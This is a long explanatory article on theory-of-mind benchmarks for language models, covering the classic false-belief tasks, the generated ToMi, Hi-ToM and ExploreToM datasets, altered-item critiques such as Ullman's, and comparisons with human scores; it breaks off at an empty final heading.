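# Benchmarks for theory of mind in language models, including ToMATO, and what each one leaves out

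## What theory-of-mind tests ask, and what a benchmark item consists of

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as beliefs, wants and feelings, to oneself and others, and to use them to predict what people will do. Psychologists have studied it in children and animals since the 1970s. Since 2018, computer scientists have also tried to measure it in language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. They usually use benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions with agreed answers, so that they can give many models the same test and compare the scores.

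The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff's *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* (1978). They showed an adult chimpanzee videotapes of a person struggling with a problem, to find out whether the animal inferred the person's purpose, for example. By their definition, an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe the states directly, and because the inferences can be used to predict behaviour.

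Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024), in *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, consulted a panel of 45 specialists and found that "theory of mind" is used in two ways. Some use it for the ability itself. Others use it for one account of how the ability works, in which people apply everyday psychological principles (for instance, that mental states differ from person to person). The panel recommended "mentalizing" for the ability. Most benchmark builders still call the ability "theory of mind", and the ambiguity returns when they interpret their scores, because a model might give the answers people give without computing them as people do. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the dispute over whether models have theory of mind to this difference between giving the same answers as people and computing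 them the same way.

### Seven kinds of mental state

In *Systematic Review and Inventory of Theory of Mind Measures for Young Children*, Beaudoin, Leblanc and colleagues (2020) found 220 different measures in 830 studies that tested children under six. They sorted the measures into seven categories, subdivided into 39 abilities, and called this classification Abilities in Theory of Mind Space (ATOMS). Several teams use ATOMS as a checklist for language models. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* and marked which of the seven categories each of 13 benchmarks covers. The table shows the two counts side by side.

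| Kind of mental state | What a test might require | Share of the 830 child studies | Benchmarks covering it, of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Saying where someone will look for an object that moved while they were out | 75.5% | 13 |
| Emotions | Inferring how someone feels, including hidden or mixed feelings | 23.9% | 2 |
| Desires | Understanding that two people may want different things | 21.4% | 4 |
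| Knowledge | Understanding that someone who did not look may not know | 19.6% | 2 |
| Percepts | Working out what someone else can see or hear | 11.7% | 3 |
| Intentions | Telling an accident from a deliberate act with the same result | 4.3% | 5 |
| Non-literal communication | Recognising sarcasm, a white lie or a social gaffe | 3.6% | 1 |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because many studies used several tests. Beliefs are the most common subject in both columns, so benchmark builders inherited this bias from child psychology.

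The categories also overlap. One test in the inventory features Ella, an elephant who is pleased to see a can of her favourite drink and does not know that it now holds a drink she dislikes. A child has to infer her pleasure from what she wants and what she falsely believes. Beaudoin and colleagues classed the test under beliefs, though it also involves desires and emotions. Classifying benchmarks requires similar judgment calls. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark made of conversations, includes questions about which characters know a certain fact. Chen and colleagues list it under beliefs only, while Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser (2025), in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models*, list it under knowledge as well. A tick in such a table means that somebody judged the benchmark to cover that kind of mental state, but does not show how many questions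 deal with it.

### Sally's marble and the Smarties box

Most of the belief tests are based on two short stories. Some version of each appears in nearly half of the 830 child studies.

In the unexpected-transfer story, an object moves while its owner is away. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the method with puppets in 1983, and Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, used it to compare autistic children with others. Their version has two dolls. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves. While she is out, Anne takes the marble from the basket and puts it in a box. Sally comes back. An experimenter can now put at least four questions to the child:

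| Question | Type | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the marble really? | Reality | In the box |
| Where was the marble in the beginning? | Memory | In the basket |
| Where will Sally look for her marble? | First-order belief | In the basket |
| Where does Anne think Sally will look for her marble? | Second-order belief | In the basket |

The reality and memory questions are controls, since a child who misses them has probably lost track of the story. The "order" of a belief question is the number of mental states the respondent has to attribute to answer it. A first-order question requires one (Sally's belief about the marble), and a second-order question requires two, one inside the other (Anne's belief about Sally's belief). Sally's belief is false here. If she had watched Anne move the marble, her belief would be true and the correct answer would be the box. Most children pass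 first-order false-belief tests between the ages of three and five, and they get better at second-order ones between five and six.

The second-order question in this story has the same answer as the first-order question, so a respondent who ignores the words "does Anne think" still gets it right. Perner and Wimmer's 1985 ice-cream van story avoids this problem. In the park, an ice-cream man tells Mary and John that he will stay there all afternoon. Mary goes home. The man then tells John that he is moving to the church, and on the way there he runs into Mary and tells her too. John doesn't know about that meeting, so he thinks Mary will go to the park, when in fact she knows the van is at the church. A respondent who confuses Mary's belief with John's belief about it will give the wrong answer.

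The Smarties task, or unexpected-contents task, uses a misleading package to create a false belief. An experimenter shows a child a box of Smarties, a brand of sweets, and asks what is in it. The child says Smarties. The experimenter opens the box to show that it holds pencils, closes it, and asks what somebody who has not looked inside will think it contains. The correct answer is "Smarties", and children generally give it by age four or five.

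Hu and colleagues reprint a text version of the task that the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave to language models. A bag is full of popcorn, but its label says "chocolate". Sam finds the bag, which she has never seen before, and reads the label but cannot see inside. The bag contains popcorn (reality), but Sam believes that it contains chocolate (first-order belief). In the original task, the child has just made the same mistake that the other person is about to make. The text version leaves out this step because the model reads about the popcorn in the opening sentence.

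### The parts of an item

A benchmark item has a context, a question, usually some options, a gold answer and a scoring rule, and each part can be flawed independently of the others. In Sam's case, the context is the story about the bag, and the question is what Sam believes. The options might be "chocolate" and "popcorn". The gold answer, the one the benchmark counts as correct, is "chocolate", and "popcorn" is the distractor. The scoring rule could be one point for choosing the gold answer and nothing otherwise.

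A child who watches a context acted out with dolls sees plenty that is not worth noticing, but readers of a written story assume that each detail matters because somebody chose to mention it. Hu and colleagues give the example of a story which states that Sam cannot taste what is in the bag. This would go without saying if the scene were acted out with a real bag, but in print it seems to hint that Sam will have to rely on the label. A narrator can also leave the reader nothing to infer, as in an example from Kim and colleagues where the story says that Carlos did not see an apple being moved and so does not know where it is.

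Some benchmarks let the model answer in its own words instead of choosing from options. This is closer to how people use chatbots, but a grader then has to decide whether each answer agrees with the gold answer. ToMChallenges, a set of variations on the Sally-Anne and Smarties stories, uses GPT-4 as the grader. Chen and colleagues point out that this is circular, because GPT-4's grades may depend on its own theory of mind.

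With options, guessing earns points. The chance level is the score that random guessing would earn on average: 50% with two options, 33% with three, 25% with four. The same score can therefore mean rather different things. One way to compare is to ask how far a model has come from chance towards a perfect score,

(score − chance level) / (100% − chance level).

A score of 70% is 40% of the way from chance to a perfect score when each question has two options, and 60% of the way when each has four. Scores on small tests are also noisy. On 100 two-option questions, guessing scores between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so a score of 57% is little evidence that a model is doing better than guessing.

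To reduce the effect of guessing, some benchmarks give credit only when a model answers every question about a story correctly. If a story has four yes-or-no questions, a model that guesses independently on each has a 1 in 16 chance (about 6%) of getting credit, compared with 50% on a single question.

Chance level assumes blind guessing, and a simple rule often does better. If all four questions about Sally's marble offer "basket" and "box" as options, the chance level is 50%, but a program that always answers "basket" scores 75% without reading the story. Researchers call such a rule or surface cue a shortcut, and much of the history of these benchmarks consists of people finding shortcuts in one benchmark and trying to remove them from the next.

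The human baseline, at the other end of the scale, is the score of people who answered a sample of the same questions. It can depend on who these people were and what instructions they had. For FANToM, Kim and colleagues recruited graduate students in computer science and gave them the same instructions as the models, with no worked examples. Other researchers have assumed, without testing, that people would get everything right. Hu and colleagues advise against this because people also get some altered items wrong that researchers had considered trivial. A human score can also be low because the gold answers are debatable.

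### When a right answer counts as evidence

Quesque and Rossetti (2020), in *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, examined psychologists' classic tests of theory of mind. They concluded that most do not require the test-taker to represent another person's mental state, and that some require no thought about mental states at all. They argue that a proper test must meet two criteria, which they call non-merging and mentalizing.

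Non-merging means that the respondent must keep its own view separate from the other person's. Kim and colleagues give an example of a question that doesn't test this. You and a friend both believe that the TV remote is on the sofa, and someone asks you where your friend thinks it is. "On the sofa" is correct, but you could have given that answer by reporting your own belief without considering your friend's.

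It is unclear how this criterion applies to a language model, which may have no view of its own about the sofa. Kim and colleagues instead compare what the model has read with what the character knows. A model normally receives the whole text of an item, so it is in effect an omniscient observer, while the character has seen or heard only part of the events. This difference, called information asymmetry, takes the place of the difference between two minds in the human test. If the model says that Sally will look in the box, its answer relies on information that Sally doesn't have.

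The mentalizing criterion requires that no simpler process can explain success on a test. Someone who sees a person laughing and says that the person is happy may only be recognising a facial expression. Recognition tests such as Reading the Mind in the Eyes therefore fail this criterion, according to *The theory of mind construct in adulthood*, while false-belief tests meet both criteria.

A false-belief story can fail the mentalizing criterion because of how it is written. In an example from Hu and colleagues, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is out. A model may predict that Anne will look in the kitchen simply because forks are usually in kitchens. Swapping the two rooms would fix this. If the correct option regularly repeats more of the question's words than the wrong one does, a model may also choose it for that reason alone. This overlap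 is harder to spot because it shows up only across many items.

The two criteria also conflict slightly. If Sally watches Anne move the marble, she will look for it in the box, where it actually is. Taken alone, this true-belief item fails non-merging in the same way as the remote control. But a benchmark without such items rewards any program that always names the old location. A benchmark therefore needs both versions of the story, scored together.

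Even with this pairing, a model may pass because it is good at retrieving an earlier state of the world. The Transmitter's article *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes a control task that Debbie Zaitchik introduced in 1990. Sally puts a ball in a basket and takes a Polaroid photograph of it, Anne moves the ball to a box, and the child is asked where the ball will be in the picture. The answer is the basket, and finding it doesn't require reasoning about beliefs, since a photograph has none. Psychologists wanted the task so they could learn whether children who fail false-belief tests have trouble with minds or just with hard questions of this form. For a language model that passes, the concern is that the same retrieval could answer both the photograph question and the question about Sally's belief.

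A benchmark score means little unless one knows how the items were made. Benchmarks differ in which mental states they cover, and in whether the questions are about a character's own mental state or that character's idea of someone else's. The moment a question refers to also matters. Sally's belief about where to find the marble is true when she leaves, false once Anne has moved it, and true again after Sally has looked in both places, but most benchmarks test only one of these moments. The kind of text matters too, because a narrator can state what the reader of a conversation has to infer.

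Benchmarks also differ in where their gold answers come from and who checks them. A program filling in a template can compute the answers from the events of the story, but a person or another language model has to judge and can be wrong. Kim and colleagues paid online workers to verify the answers to their multiple-choice belief questions, and threw out the question sets that the workers marked as erroneous, about 8.6% of the total.

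## Stories about moved objects, generated from templates: ToMi, Hi-ToM and ExploreToM

The simplest way to get thousands of belief questions is to have a program write variations on the Sally-Anne story by combining a few sentence patterns (someone enters a room, someone moves an object). The questions take almost no work to produce, but the stories are so regular that a model may find many ways to answer correctly without tracking what anyone believes.

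### The 2018 dataset

*Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues, 2018) uses three story templates. In each, Anne and Sally enter a kitchen, the milk is in the fridge, and Anne moves it to the pantry. In the true-belief story, Sally stays and watches. In the false-belief story, she leaves before the move. In the second-order false-belief story, Sally leaves, Anne moves the milk and leaves too, and then Sally comes back. All containers are assumed to be transparent, so Sally sees the milk in the pantry as soon as she returns, but Anne doesn't know that Sally has seen it.

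Each story can end with any of four questions, which makes 12 combinations:

| Question | True-belief story | False-belief story | Second-order false-belief story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was the milk at the beginning? | Fridge | Fridge | Fridge |
| Where is the milk really? | Pantry | Pantry | Pantry |
| Where will Sally look for the milk? | Pantry | Fridge | Pantry |
| Where does Anne think that Sally searches for the milk? | Pantry | Fridge | Fridge |

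A program can do well here while ignoring who came and went. If it always names the old location for memory and second-order questions, and the new location for reality and first-order questions, it gets 10 of the 12 combinations right, or 83%. It can use the length of the story to get the other two right, because the example stories have four, five and seven sentences.

Nematzadeh and colleagues trained four kinds of small neural network, the models of the time, on 10,000 examples from the dataset. The best version of each scored 100% when stories had one episode. When stories had several episodes, the scores fell to between 82% and 94%, and adding irrelevant sentences lowered them to between 77% and 89%.

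One of these networks often failed first-order questions while passing second-order ones, the opposite of what psychologists find in people. Nematzadeh and colleagues suspected that this was because the second-order answer is the same in both false-belief stories, while the first-order answer differs. To test this, they changed the gold answers so that the first-order answer was also (wrongly) the same in both. The network's median accuracy rose to nearly 100%, which suggests it had been matching answers to story structure. Cutting the network's memory from 50 sentences to 10, so that it held at most two episodes, also raised its accuracy on the hardest combination from 5.1% to 97.5%.

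### How ToMi generates a story

Le, Boureau and Nickel (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*, kept the three story types but randomised the order of events and added distractions, so that a story's shape would no longer give away its type. Their dataset is called ToMi. Its generator works as follows:

1. It picks two rooms, an object and its container in one of them, and a second container in the same room.
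2. It picks two characters and decides at random which will play Sally and which Anne. Both enter the room with the object, in random order, and a sentence gives the object's location.
3. It decides whether Sally will change rooms once or twice. If once, Anne moves the object and Sally leaves, in random order. If twice, it shuffles the move with Sally's two changes of room. Once out, she may come back or go to the other room. When her second change comes last, there is a 50% chance that Anne leaves just before it.
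4. It inserts distractions: a third character who may wander in and out of either room, and up to two remarks such as "Noah hates the drawer".
5. It works out which of the three types the story belongs to, and discards the story if it already has enough of that type.

For the last step, the program needs a record of every character's beliefs. Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023) state the rule for keeping this record in general form in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, and use it in their own belief tracker. Let B(p) be where character p thinks the object is, and B(p, q) where p thinks that q thinks it is. Let W be the set of characters who witness an event, which in these stories means the characters in the room. The event changes B(p) only if p is in W, and B(p, q) only if both p and q are in W. A character who enters a room also learns where the things in it are.

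Here is a story that ToMi's generator could produce, without distractions:

1. Mia entered the kitchen.
2. Noah entered the kitchen.
3. The plum is in the bowl.
4. Mia exited the kitchen.
5. Noah moved the plum to the drawer.
6. Noah exited the kitchen.
7. Mia entered the kitchen.

| After line | Real location | Mia thinks | Noah thinks | Noah thinks Mia thinks | Mia thinks Noah thinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
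| 3 | Bowl | Bowl | Bowl | Bowl | Bowl |
| 5 | Drawer | Bowl | Drawer | Bowl | Bowl |
| 7 | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer | Bowl | Bowl |

At line 5 Noah is the only witness, so only his belief changes. At line 7 Mia sees the plum in the drawer with no other witness, so Noah does not know that she has seen it. The answer to "Where does Noah think that Mia searches for the plum?" is therefore the bowl. A model that ignores "does Noah think" will answer with the drawer.

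The last column is less convincing. Mia left Noah alone with the plum and came back to find it somewhere else, so she would probably guess that he had moved it. Under the rule, she still thinks that he thinks it is in the bowl, because they were never in the room together after the move. A benchmark that included this question would score a sensible answer as wrong.

### Faults and corrections in ToMi

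The shuffling left some regularities. In every ToMi story, Anne moves the object once, and there are only two places it can be. The answer to the memory question is always the old container, and the answer to the reality question is always the new one, so both questions are poor controls. Sclar, Kumar and colleagues found that models trained on ToMi did badly when the test sentences were reworded or the stories had a slightly different structure.

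Some stories are also unclear about who could have seen what. In one template from the same paper, Oliver and Ethan are in the front yard, an object is in the basket, and Ethan goes to the kitchen. Oliver then moves the object to another container, and the model must answer where Ethan thinks it is. The gold answer is always the basket, but the story doesn't specify which room either container is in. In a small study, people agreed with the gold answer 80% of the time when Oliver moved a hat to a box, and 20% of the time when he moved an apple to a pantry. A pantry is probably near the kitchen, so readers assumed that Ethan would see the apple there. Sclar, Kumar and colleagues fixed this by adding a sentence with the container's room after each placement or move. They also corrected some mislabelled second-order questions.

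The assumption that containers are transparent causes a related problem. If Mia could not see into the drawer when she came back, she would still believe that the plum was in the bowl, and Noah would be right about what she believes. With two characters and one move, the second-order false-belief type is possible only if a returning character can see where the object is, but this isn't stated in the story.

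Other researchers cleaned up the ToMi data too. *How FaR Are Large Language Models From Agents with Theory-of-Mind?* (2023) uses a version from which a 2022 project removed errors, and *TimeToM* (2024) uses an updated version that it credits partly to work from 2021. Another variant, Percept-ToMi, records who perceived each event. A "ToMi score" can therefore refer to any of several test sets, so scores from different papers are only roughly comparable.

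GPT-3 scored about 54% on ToMi in 2023, close to the chance level of 50%. It scored 92% with the tracker from *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, which records each character's beliefs and gives the model only the sentences that fit the belief in question. *PICTURE* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) reports newer scores, though the strongest model in its main comparison, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. On 1,000 questions, GPT-4o scored 74.6% when it answered directly, 78.9% when it reasoned step by step, and 91.8% when prompted to first write down what the character does and does not know.

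GPT-4o did better on the false-belief questions alone (80.2% when answering directly) than on the whole set, so it must have done worse on the other questions, and false beliefs were not its main difficulty. For weaker models, part of the problem was deciding who perceived what. Jeon and Lee examined 50 false-belief questions that GPT-3.5 had answered with an older method, in which the model first deletes whatever the character did not witness. GPT-3.5 deleted events that the character did witness in 30% of the questions, and kept events that the character missed in 18%.

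### Hi-ToM: four minds deep, with lies

ToMi stops at second-order beliefs. *HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extends to the fourth order, with questions of the form "Where does Ana think Ben thinks Cal thinks Dee thinks the pear is?" Each story has five characters and one to three chapters. In a typical chapter, the characters enter a room together, then leave one at a time after either moving the object or leaving it alone. The stories average 26 lines and seven containers, compared with nine and two in ToMi. The correct containers are spread fairly evenly through the story, so a model gains less by always naming the first or last one.

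A fourth-order question can sometimes be answered without reasoning about nested beliefs. Suppose everyone enters together in a one-chapter story and nobody talks afterwards. By the witness rule, only events that all four characters in the question saw can change the nested belief, and the last such event happened before the first of them left. The question therefore has the same answer as "Where was the pear when the first of these four people went out?" A 2026 audit searched Hi-ToM and other benchmarks for shortcuts.

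This rule is not enough for the half of the stories that include communication. In these, a character who has left the room may try to deceive others about the object, either publicly or by telling one other character in private. Listeners believe only speakers who left the room after they did, since those speakers may have seen more. If Ana left before Ben, she believes what he tells her, but he ignores what she tells him. Hi-ToM also assumes that speakers think everyone trusts them, so Ana thinks Ben believed her.

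These conventions make some gold answers debatable. Each question comes with a list of assumptions, including that characters tend to lie, that they tend to trust those who left later, and that everyone knows the order in which people left. From these, a careful reader could conclude that Ana expects Ben to ignore her. The list omits the convention that speakers think everyone trusts them, so a model can lose a point for reasoning correctly from the listed assumptions.

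In 2023, GPT-4 answered 58% of the questions correctly, and 60% with step-by-step reasoning. Claude-instant scored 46% both ways, GPT-3.5 scored 28% and 36%, and Guanaco, an open model, scored 33% and 31%. He and colleagues also report joint accuracy, which credits an answer only if the model also got all the lower-order questions about the story right. This fell from nearly perfect on reality questions to nearly zero at the fourth order. Joint accuracy would fall even if a model did equally well on every question. A model with an independent 80% chance of getting each question right would score 80% on reality questions and 33% at the fourth order. But ordinary accuracy also dropped sharply, and GPT-4's was a little over 20% at the fourth order in the hardest conditions.

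Many of GPT-4's wrong answers were answers to an easier question than the one asked. Its fourth-order answer matched its first-order answer 59.8% of the time, while the correct answers to the two questions match only 22.2% of the time. As the number of deceptive statements in a story rose from none to four, GPT-4's joint accuracy fell by 32 points on first-order questions and by 11 points on fourth-order questions, where it started lower.

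In *Mind the Perspective*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 400 Hi-ToM questions, 80 for each order. Each question had 15 options, so random guessing would score about 7%. The table shows the models' scores with step-by-step reasoning. The last column shows their overall scores with RecToM, a method the researchers designed.

| Model | Reality | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Overall | Overall with RecToM |
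|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 88.75% | 60% | 68.75% | 71.25% | 77.75% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 85% | 83.75% | 92.25% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 95% | 88.75% | 83.75% | 85% | 90.5% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 100% | 93.75% | 65% | 62.5% | 58.75% | 76% | 99.5% |

Accuracy no longer falls steeply as the order of belief rises. GPT-5.4 even did better at the fourth order than at the second, though with 80 questions at each order, the difference could be partly noise. All four models correctly answered every question about where the object really was, so story length alone no longer explains the errors.

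RecToM takes the characters in a question one at a time. It works out what Ana observed and what she would believe about the rest, then uses her version of events as the story from which to work out Ben's, and so on. After the last character, the belief question has become a question about where the object is. The near-perfect scores are not very surprising, because the method includes Hi-ToM's own rules about who observes what and follows much the same procedure as the program that produced the gold answers. In the standard version, ordinary code does part of the bookkeeping, but GPT-5.4 still scored 100% when the model did that part itself. GPT-5.4 could evidently carry out the computation when given the procedure, but often did not when only told to reason step by step.

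### ExploreToM: searching for stories that a model fails

Most randomly generated stories are easy. In *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) generated stories at random from ToMi's three actions (entering, leaving and moving an object). Only 13% to 32% of the stories, varying with the number of people and moves, supported a question whose answer depended on whose mind it was about. Their generator, ExploreToM, searches for stories that lead a particular model to answer questions incorrectly.

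A story in ExploreToM is a sequence of actions. Each action changes a state made up of the facts, what each person believes about them, and what each person believes that each other person believes. The researchers wrote the update rules by hand. When Beth leaves the kitchen, for example, everyone there learns that she has left and knows that the others there know it, while everyone elsewhere still believes that she is in the kitchen. Besides ToMi's actions, people can carry things between rooms, change an object (by salting an apple, say), and talk in private or in front of the whole room. Someone may also watch in secret, or be in the room but too distracted to notice an event. In ToMi, people always perceive what happens in the room they are in and never perceive what happens elsewhere.

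A language model supplies a plausible setting and can later rewrite the finished plot as more natural prose. It does not help produce the questions or the gold answers.

The search uses a version of A*, a standard algorithm for finding good paths through a large space of possibilities. It starts with an empty story and adds three actions at a time. Each partial story s gets a score, and the search prefers to extend stories with low scores:

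f(s) = g(s) + h(s), where h(s) = 0.1 × (1 − share of continuations that meet the requirements)

Here g(s) is the target model's accuracy on questions about the story so far, and h(s) is the share of 50 random continuations that fail to meet the requirements for a finished story, such as having three people and two rooms. If the model answers 60% of the questions about one partial story correctly, and 80% of the continuations meet the requirements, the score is 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.62. If the model gets 30% right on another story, and 20% of the continuations meet the requirements, the score is 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.38. The search extends the second story first because its score is lower. Since h(s) is multiplied by 0.1, the model's accuracy affects the score much more than the requirements do.

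ExploreToM's best-known results are accuracies of 0% for Llama 3.1 70B and 9% for GPT-4o. Each is the model's lowest score on first-order questions across 18 sets of stories, found by searching for stories that the same model would fail. The scores show that such stories exist, but they are not estimates of how often the models fail in general. GPT-4o's scores on the 18 sets ranged from 9% to 77%. It scored 61% on a random sample of the stories found for it, with second-order questions included, and 68% on stories found for Llama. The search helped only slightly, since Llama's accuracy was just 2 points higher when Sclar, Yu and colleagues instead generated random stories with the same budget and kept the hardest.

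Many of the failures had little to do with differing beliefs. GPT-4o correctly answered 58% of the questions whose answer depends on which person they are about, but only 37% of those that have the same answer for everyone. The other two models showed the same pattern. The models apparently struggled to keep track of several objects, rooms and people even when no one was mistaken.

ExploreToM's gold answers are reliable for the bare plots, where human checkers agreed with 99% of the answers in a sample of 100 questions. Agreement was 89% after a language model had rewritten the plots as prose. The rewritten stories were also easier by 12 points on average, partly because the rewriting sometimes spelled out what a character knew. For this reason, Sclar, Yu and colleagues use the bare plots for testing and the prose only for training. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning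 in Language Models?* (2025) lists 13,309 questions based on 619 plots for ExploreToM and 5,994 questions for ToMi.

The ExploreToM paper trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 79,700 questions and answers from ExploreToM and tested it on five other benchmarks: ToMi, Hi-ToM, BigToM, OpenToM and FANToM. BigToM and OpenToM have more natural stories than ToMi and Hi-ToM, and FANToM consists of conversations.

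| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 68% | 95% |
| Hi-ToM | 30% | 59% |
| BigToM | 75% | 81% |
| OpenToM (F1 score) | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| FANToM | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The gains were large on the two benchmarks that use the same kind of template and small or absent elsewhere. Sclar, Yu and colleagues attribute the FANToM result to the length of its items, which can exceed 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while the training items had at most 300. They may be right, but the pattern could also mean that the model learned the rules of these stories rather than a more general ability. A high ToMi score is therefore weak evidence of theory of mind if the model may have seen such stories in training.

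### Beliefs about places, and little else

Nearly all the questions in these datasets are about where someone thinks an object is. No character wants the object, regrets moving it or tries to hide it. The only attitudes in a ToMi story are in sentences like "Noah hates the drawer", which serve as noise. ExploreToM adds questions about whether someone knows that an apple has salt on it or that a topic came up in conversation, but these are still about knowledge and belief. Emotions and intentions are harder to compute from a list of events, and people disagree about them more.

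The characters don't hold conversations either. In Hi-ToM they make one-sentence claims after leaving a room, and ExploreToM's plots mention that two people discussed a topic but don't include what they said. So a model never has to infer from someone's words that they have misunderstood something.

None of these datasets includes questions about when a belief changed, though the generators have the information needed to produce them. A program could use the table for Mia and Noah to generate questions about where Mia thought the plum was before she came back (the bowl), or which event changed her mind (her return to the kitchen). ExploreToM comes closest, with questions such as which container held an object before a certain action, but those are about the object's actual location. All of its belief questions are about the end of the story.

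## Human tests given to models, altered items and searches for shortcuts

Large language models can answer questions about a story without special training on such stories, so researchers can also give them the tests that psychologists wrote for people. These tests are short, but people have taken them too, so a model's score can be compared with human scores. The tests are also famous. Many books and web pages describe the Sally-Anne and Smarties tasks, so a model may answer correctly just because it has learned how such stories go.

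An early comparison, *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022), gave people and GPT-3 the same passages about moved objects. Both were more likely to answer that a character believed an object was in its old place if the character had not seen it move. But GPT-3's predictions did not fully account for the pattern in people's answers.

### The popcorn bag, with and without a view inside

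The dispute began in early 2023, when Kosinski reported that the best version of GPT-3.5 solved false-belief tasks about as well as nine-year-old children. The published version (2024) compared 11 models. According to Hu and colleagues, GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks in it, about as many as six-year-olds do. GPT-4 is stronger than GPT-3.5 but matched younger children, so the two versions can't have used the same measure. According to Kosinski, either the models now have theory of mind, or the classic tests do not measure it and psychologists should reconsider them.

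Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, replied by changing the stories so that the character was no longer mistaken. The table shows Kosinski's popcorn story, condensed, beside Ullman's altered version, with the probabilities GPT-3.5 gave each word.

| | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| The bag | Full of popcorn, no chocolate. Sam cannot see inside. | Full of popcorn, no chocolate. The plastic is transparent. |
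| The label | "Chocolate" | "Chocolate" |
| What happens | Sam finds the bag, which is new to her, and reads the label. | The same |
| What Sam should believe is inside | Chocolate | Popcorn |
| "She believes that the bag is full of ..." | Chocolate 99%, popcorn 0% | Chocolate 95%, popcorn 0% |
| "She is delighted ... She loves eating ..." | Chocolate 82%, popcorn 14% | Chocolate 36%, popcorn 58% |

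GPT-3.5 got the belief sentence wrong in the altered version, but it favoured the right word in the last row, so the transparent plastic had some effect. An earlier version of Ullman's paper also reported a failure in that row. Ullman later traced that failure to a double space in the prompt, which had made "chocolate" the more likely word.

The model also predicted that Sam would believe the bag held chocolate when she could not read (98%), when a friend she trusted had told her about the popcorn (97%), and when she had filled the bag and written the label herself (87%). Ullman made similar changes to a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 still predicted that John would think the cat was where he had left it when the containers were transparent, when the cat was on them instead of in them, and when Mark had phoned to tell him about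 the move. It even predicted that Mark, who had moved the cat, would think the cat was in the basket.

Some of these stories are slightly ambiguous. The altered cat stories keep the original's statement that John does not know what happened while he was away. This is still true with a transparent box, because he can see where the cat is without knowing how it got there, but a reader could easily take it as a hint that he is mistaken about where the cat is. However, Ullman found that GPT-3.5 made the same errors with transparent containers even when John looked carefully around the room.

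Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a good average. If a machine answers 100 simple multiplication questions correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised a table instead of learning to multiply. The analogy is fair only up to a point, because people who know long multiplication also get 213 × 261 wrong sometimes, so the kind of mistake matters. GPT-3.5's mistakes look bad in this respect because it usually gave more than 90% probability to an answer that ignored the one crucial detail.

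Ullman also rejects Kosinski's claim that we must either doubt the tests or accept that models that pass them have theory of mind. A test can be valid for people and still be poor evidence about a machine, because we have other reasons to think people pass it by reasoning about minds.

### Clever Hans

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to hints from its owner. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, asked whether language models pass the tests in a similar way. They ran 15 models on six tasks, including a new set of 183 questions based on Kosinski's stories. The new set adds true-belief versions, which Kosinski's preprint lacked, and up to four altered versions of each story, following Ullman's methods.

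On the moved-object stories, GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the originals and 83.3% when somebody had told the character about the move. It scored 0% both when the containers were transparent and when the object was on them instead of in them. An older model, text-davinci-002, scored 66.7% and 71.4% on those two alterations.

Text-davinci-002 may have scored higher than GPT-4 just because it named the object's real location more often, not because it was better at theory of mind. The real location is the correct answer to both kinds of altered story, and older models did worse on the originals. GPT-4 apparently treated every one of these altered stories as an ordinary Sally-Anne story, since it scored 0% where guessing would get about half right.

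Similarly, a model could do very well on one of the other tasks and badly on the next. One small model correctly answered 96% of questions about the behaviour of animated triangles and circles. But GPT-4 scored 27% on a set of stories about social gaffes, less than it would have got by always giving the most common answer.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures on altered items. People seldom write down the obvious, so training data contains few stories in which someone looks at a bag of popcorn and concludes that it is popcorn. Newer models are also trained to be helpful, which may lead them to treat every detail as relevant, including an unnecessary label.

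They conclude that a model which fails even one theory-of-mind task does not have theory of mind in general. By this very strict standard, an adult who misses one question about a gaffe would not have it either.

### The same tests with human samples

Other teams compared models directly with people and got results more favourable to the models. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan and colleagues, 2024) used a battery of tests. According to Hu and colleagues, GPT-4 performed at or above the human level on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection.

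Street and colleagues (2024) tested higher-order reasoning and found that GPT-4 and Google's Flan-PaLM performed at or near the level of adults overall, and that GPT-4 did better than people on sixth-order questions. A sixth-order statement nests six mental states, for example that Ana thinks Ben hopes Cal believes Dee wants Eve to know that Finn is angry. People struggle to keep such a sentence in memory, whereas a model has access to the whole text at every step. GPT-4 may therefore have outscored people for reasons that have little to do with understanding minds.

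Strachan and colleagues also gave people the altered stories. People did worse on these than on the originals but still scored well above the models. The alterations make the stories harder for everyone, so some drop in a model's score is to be expected, but the added difficulty can't explain a fall from 97.5% to 0%.

### Same answers or same procedure

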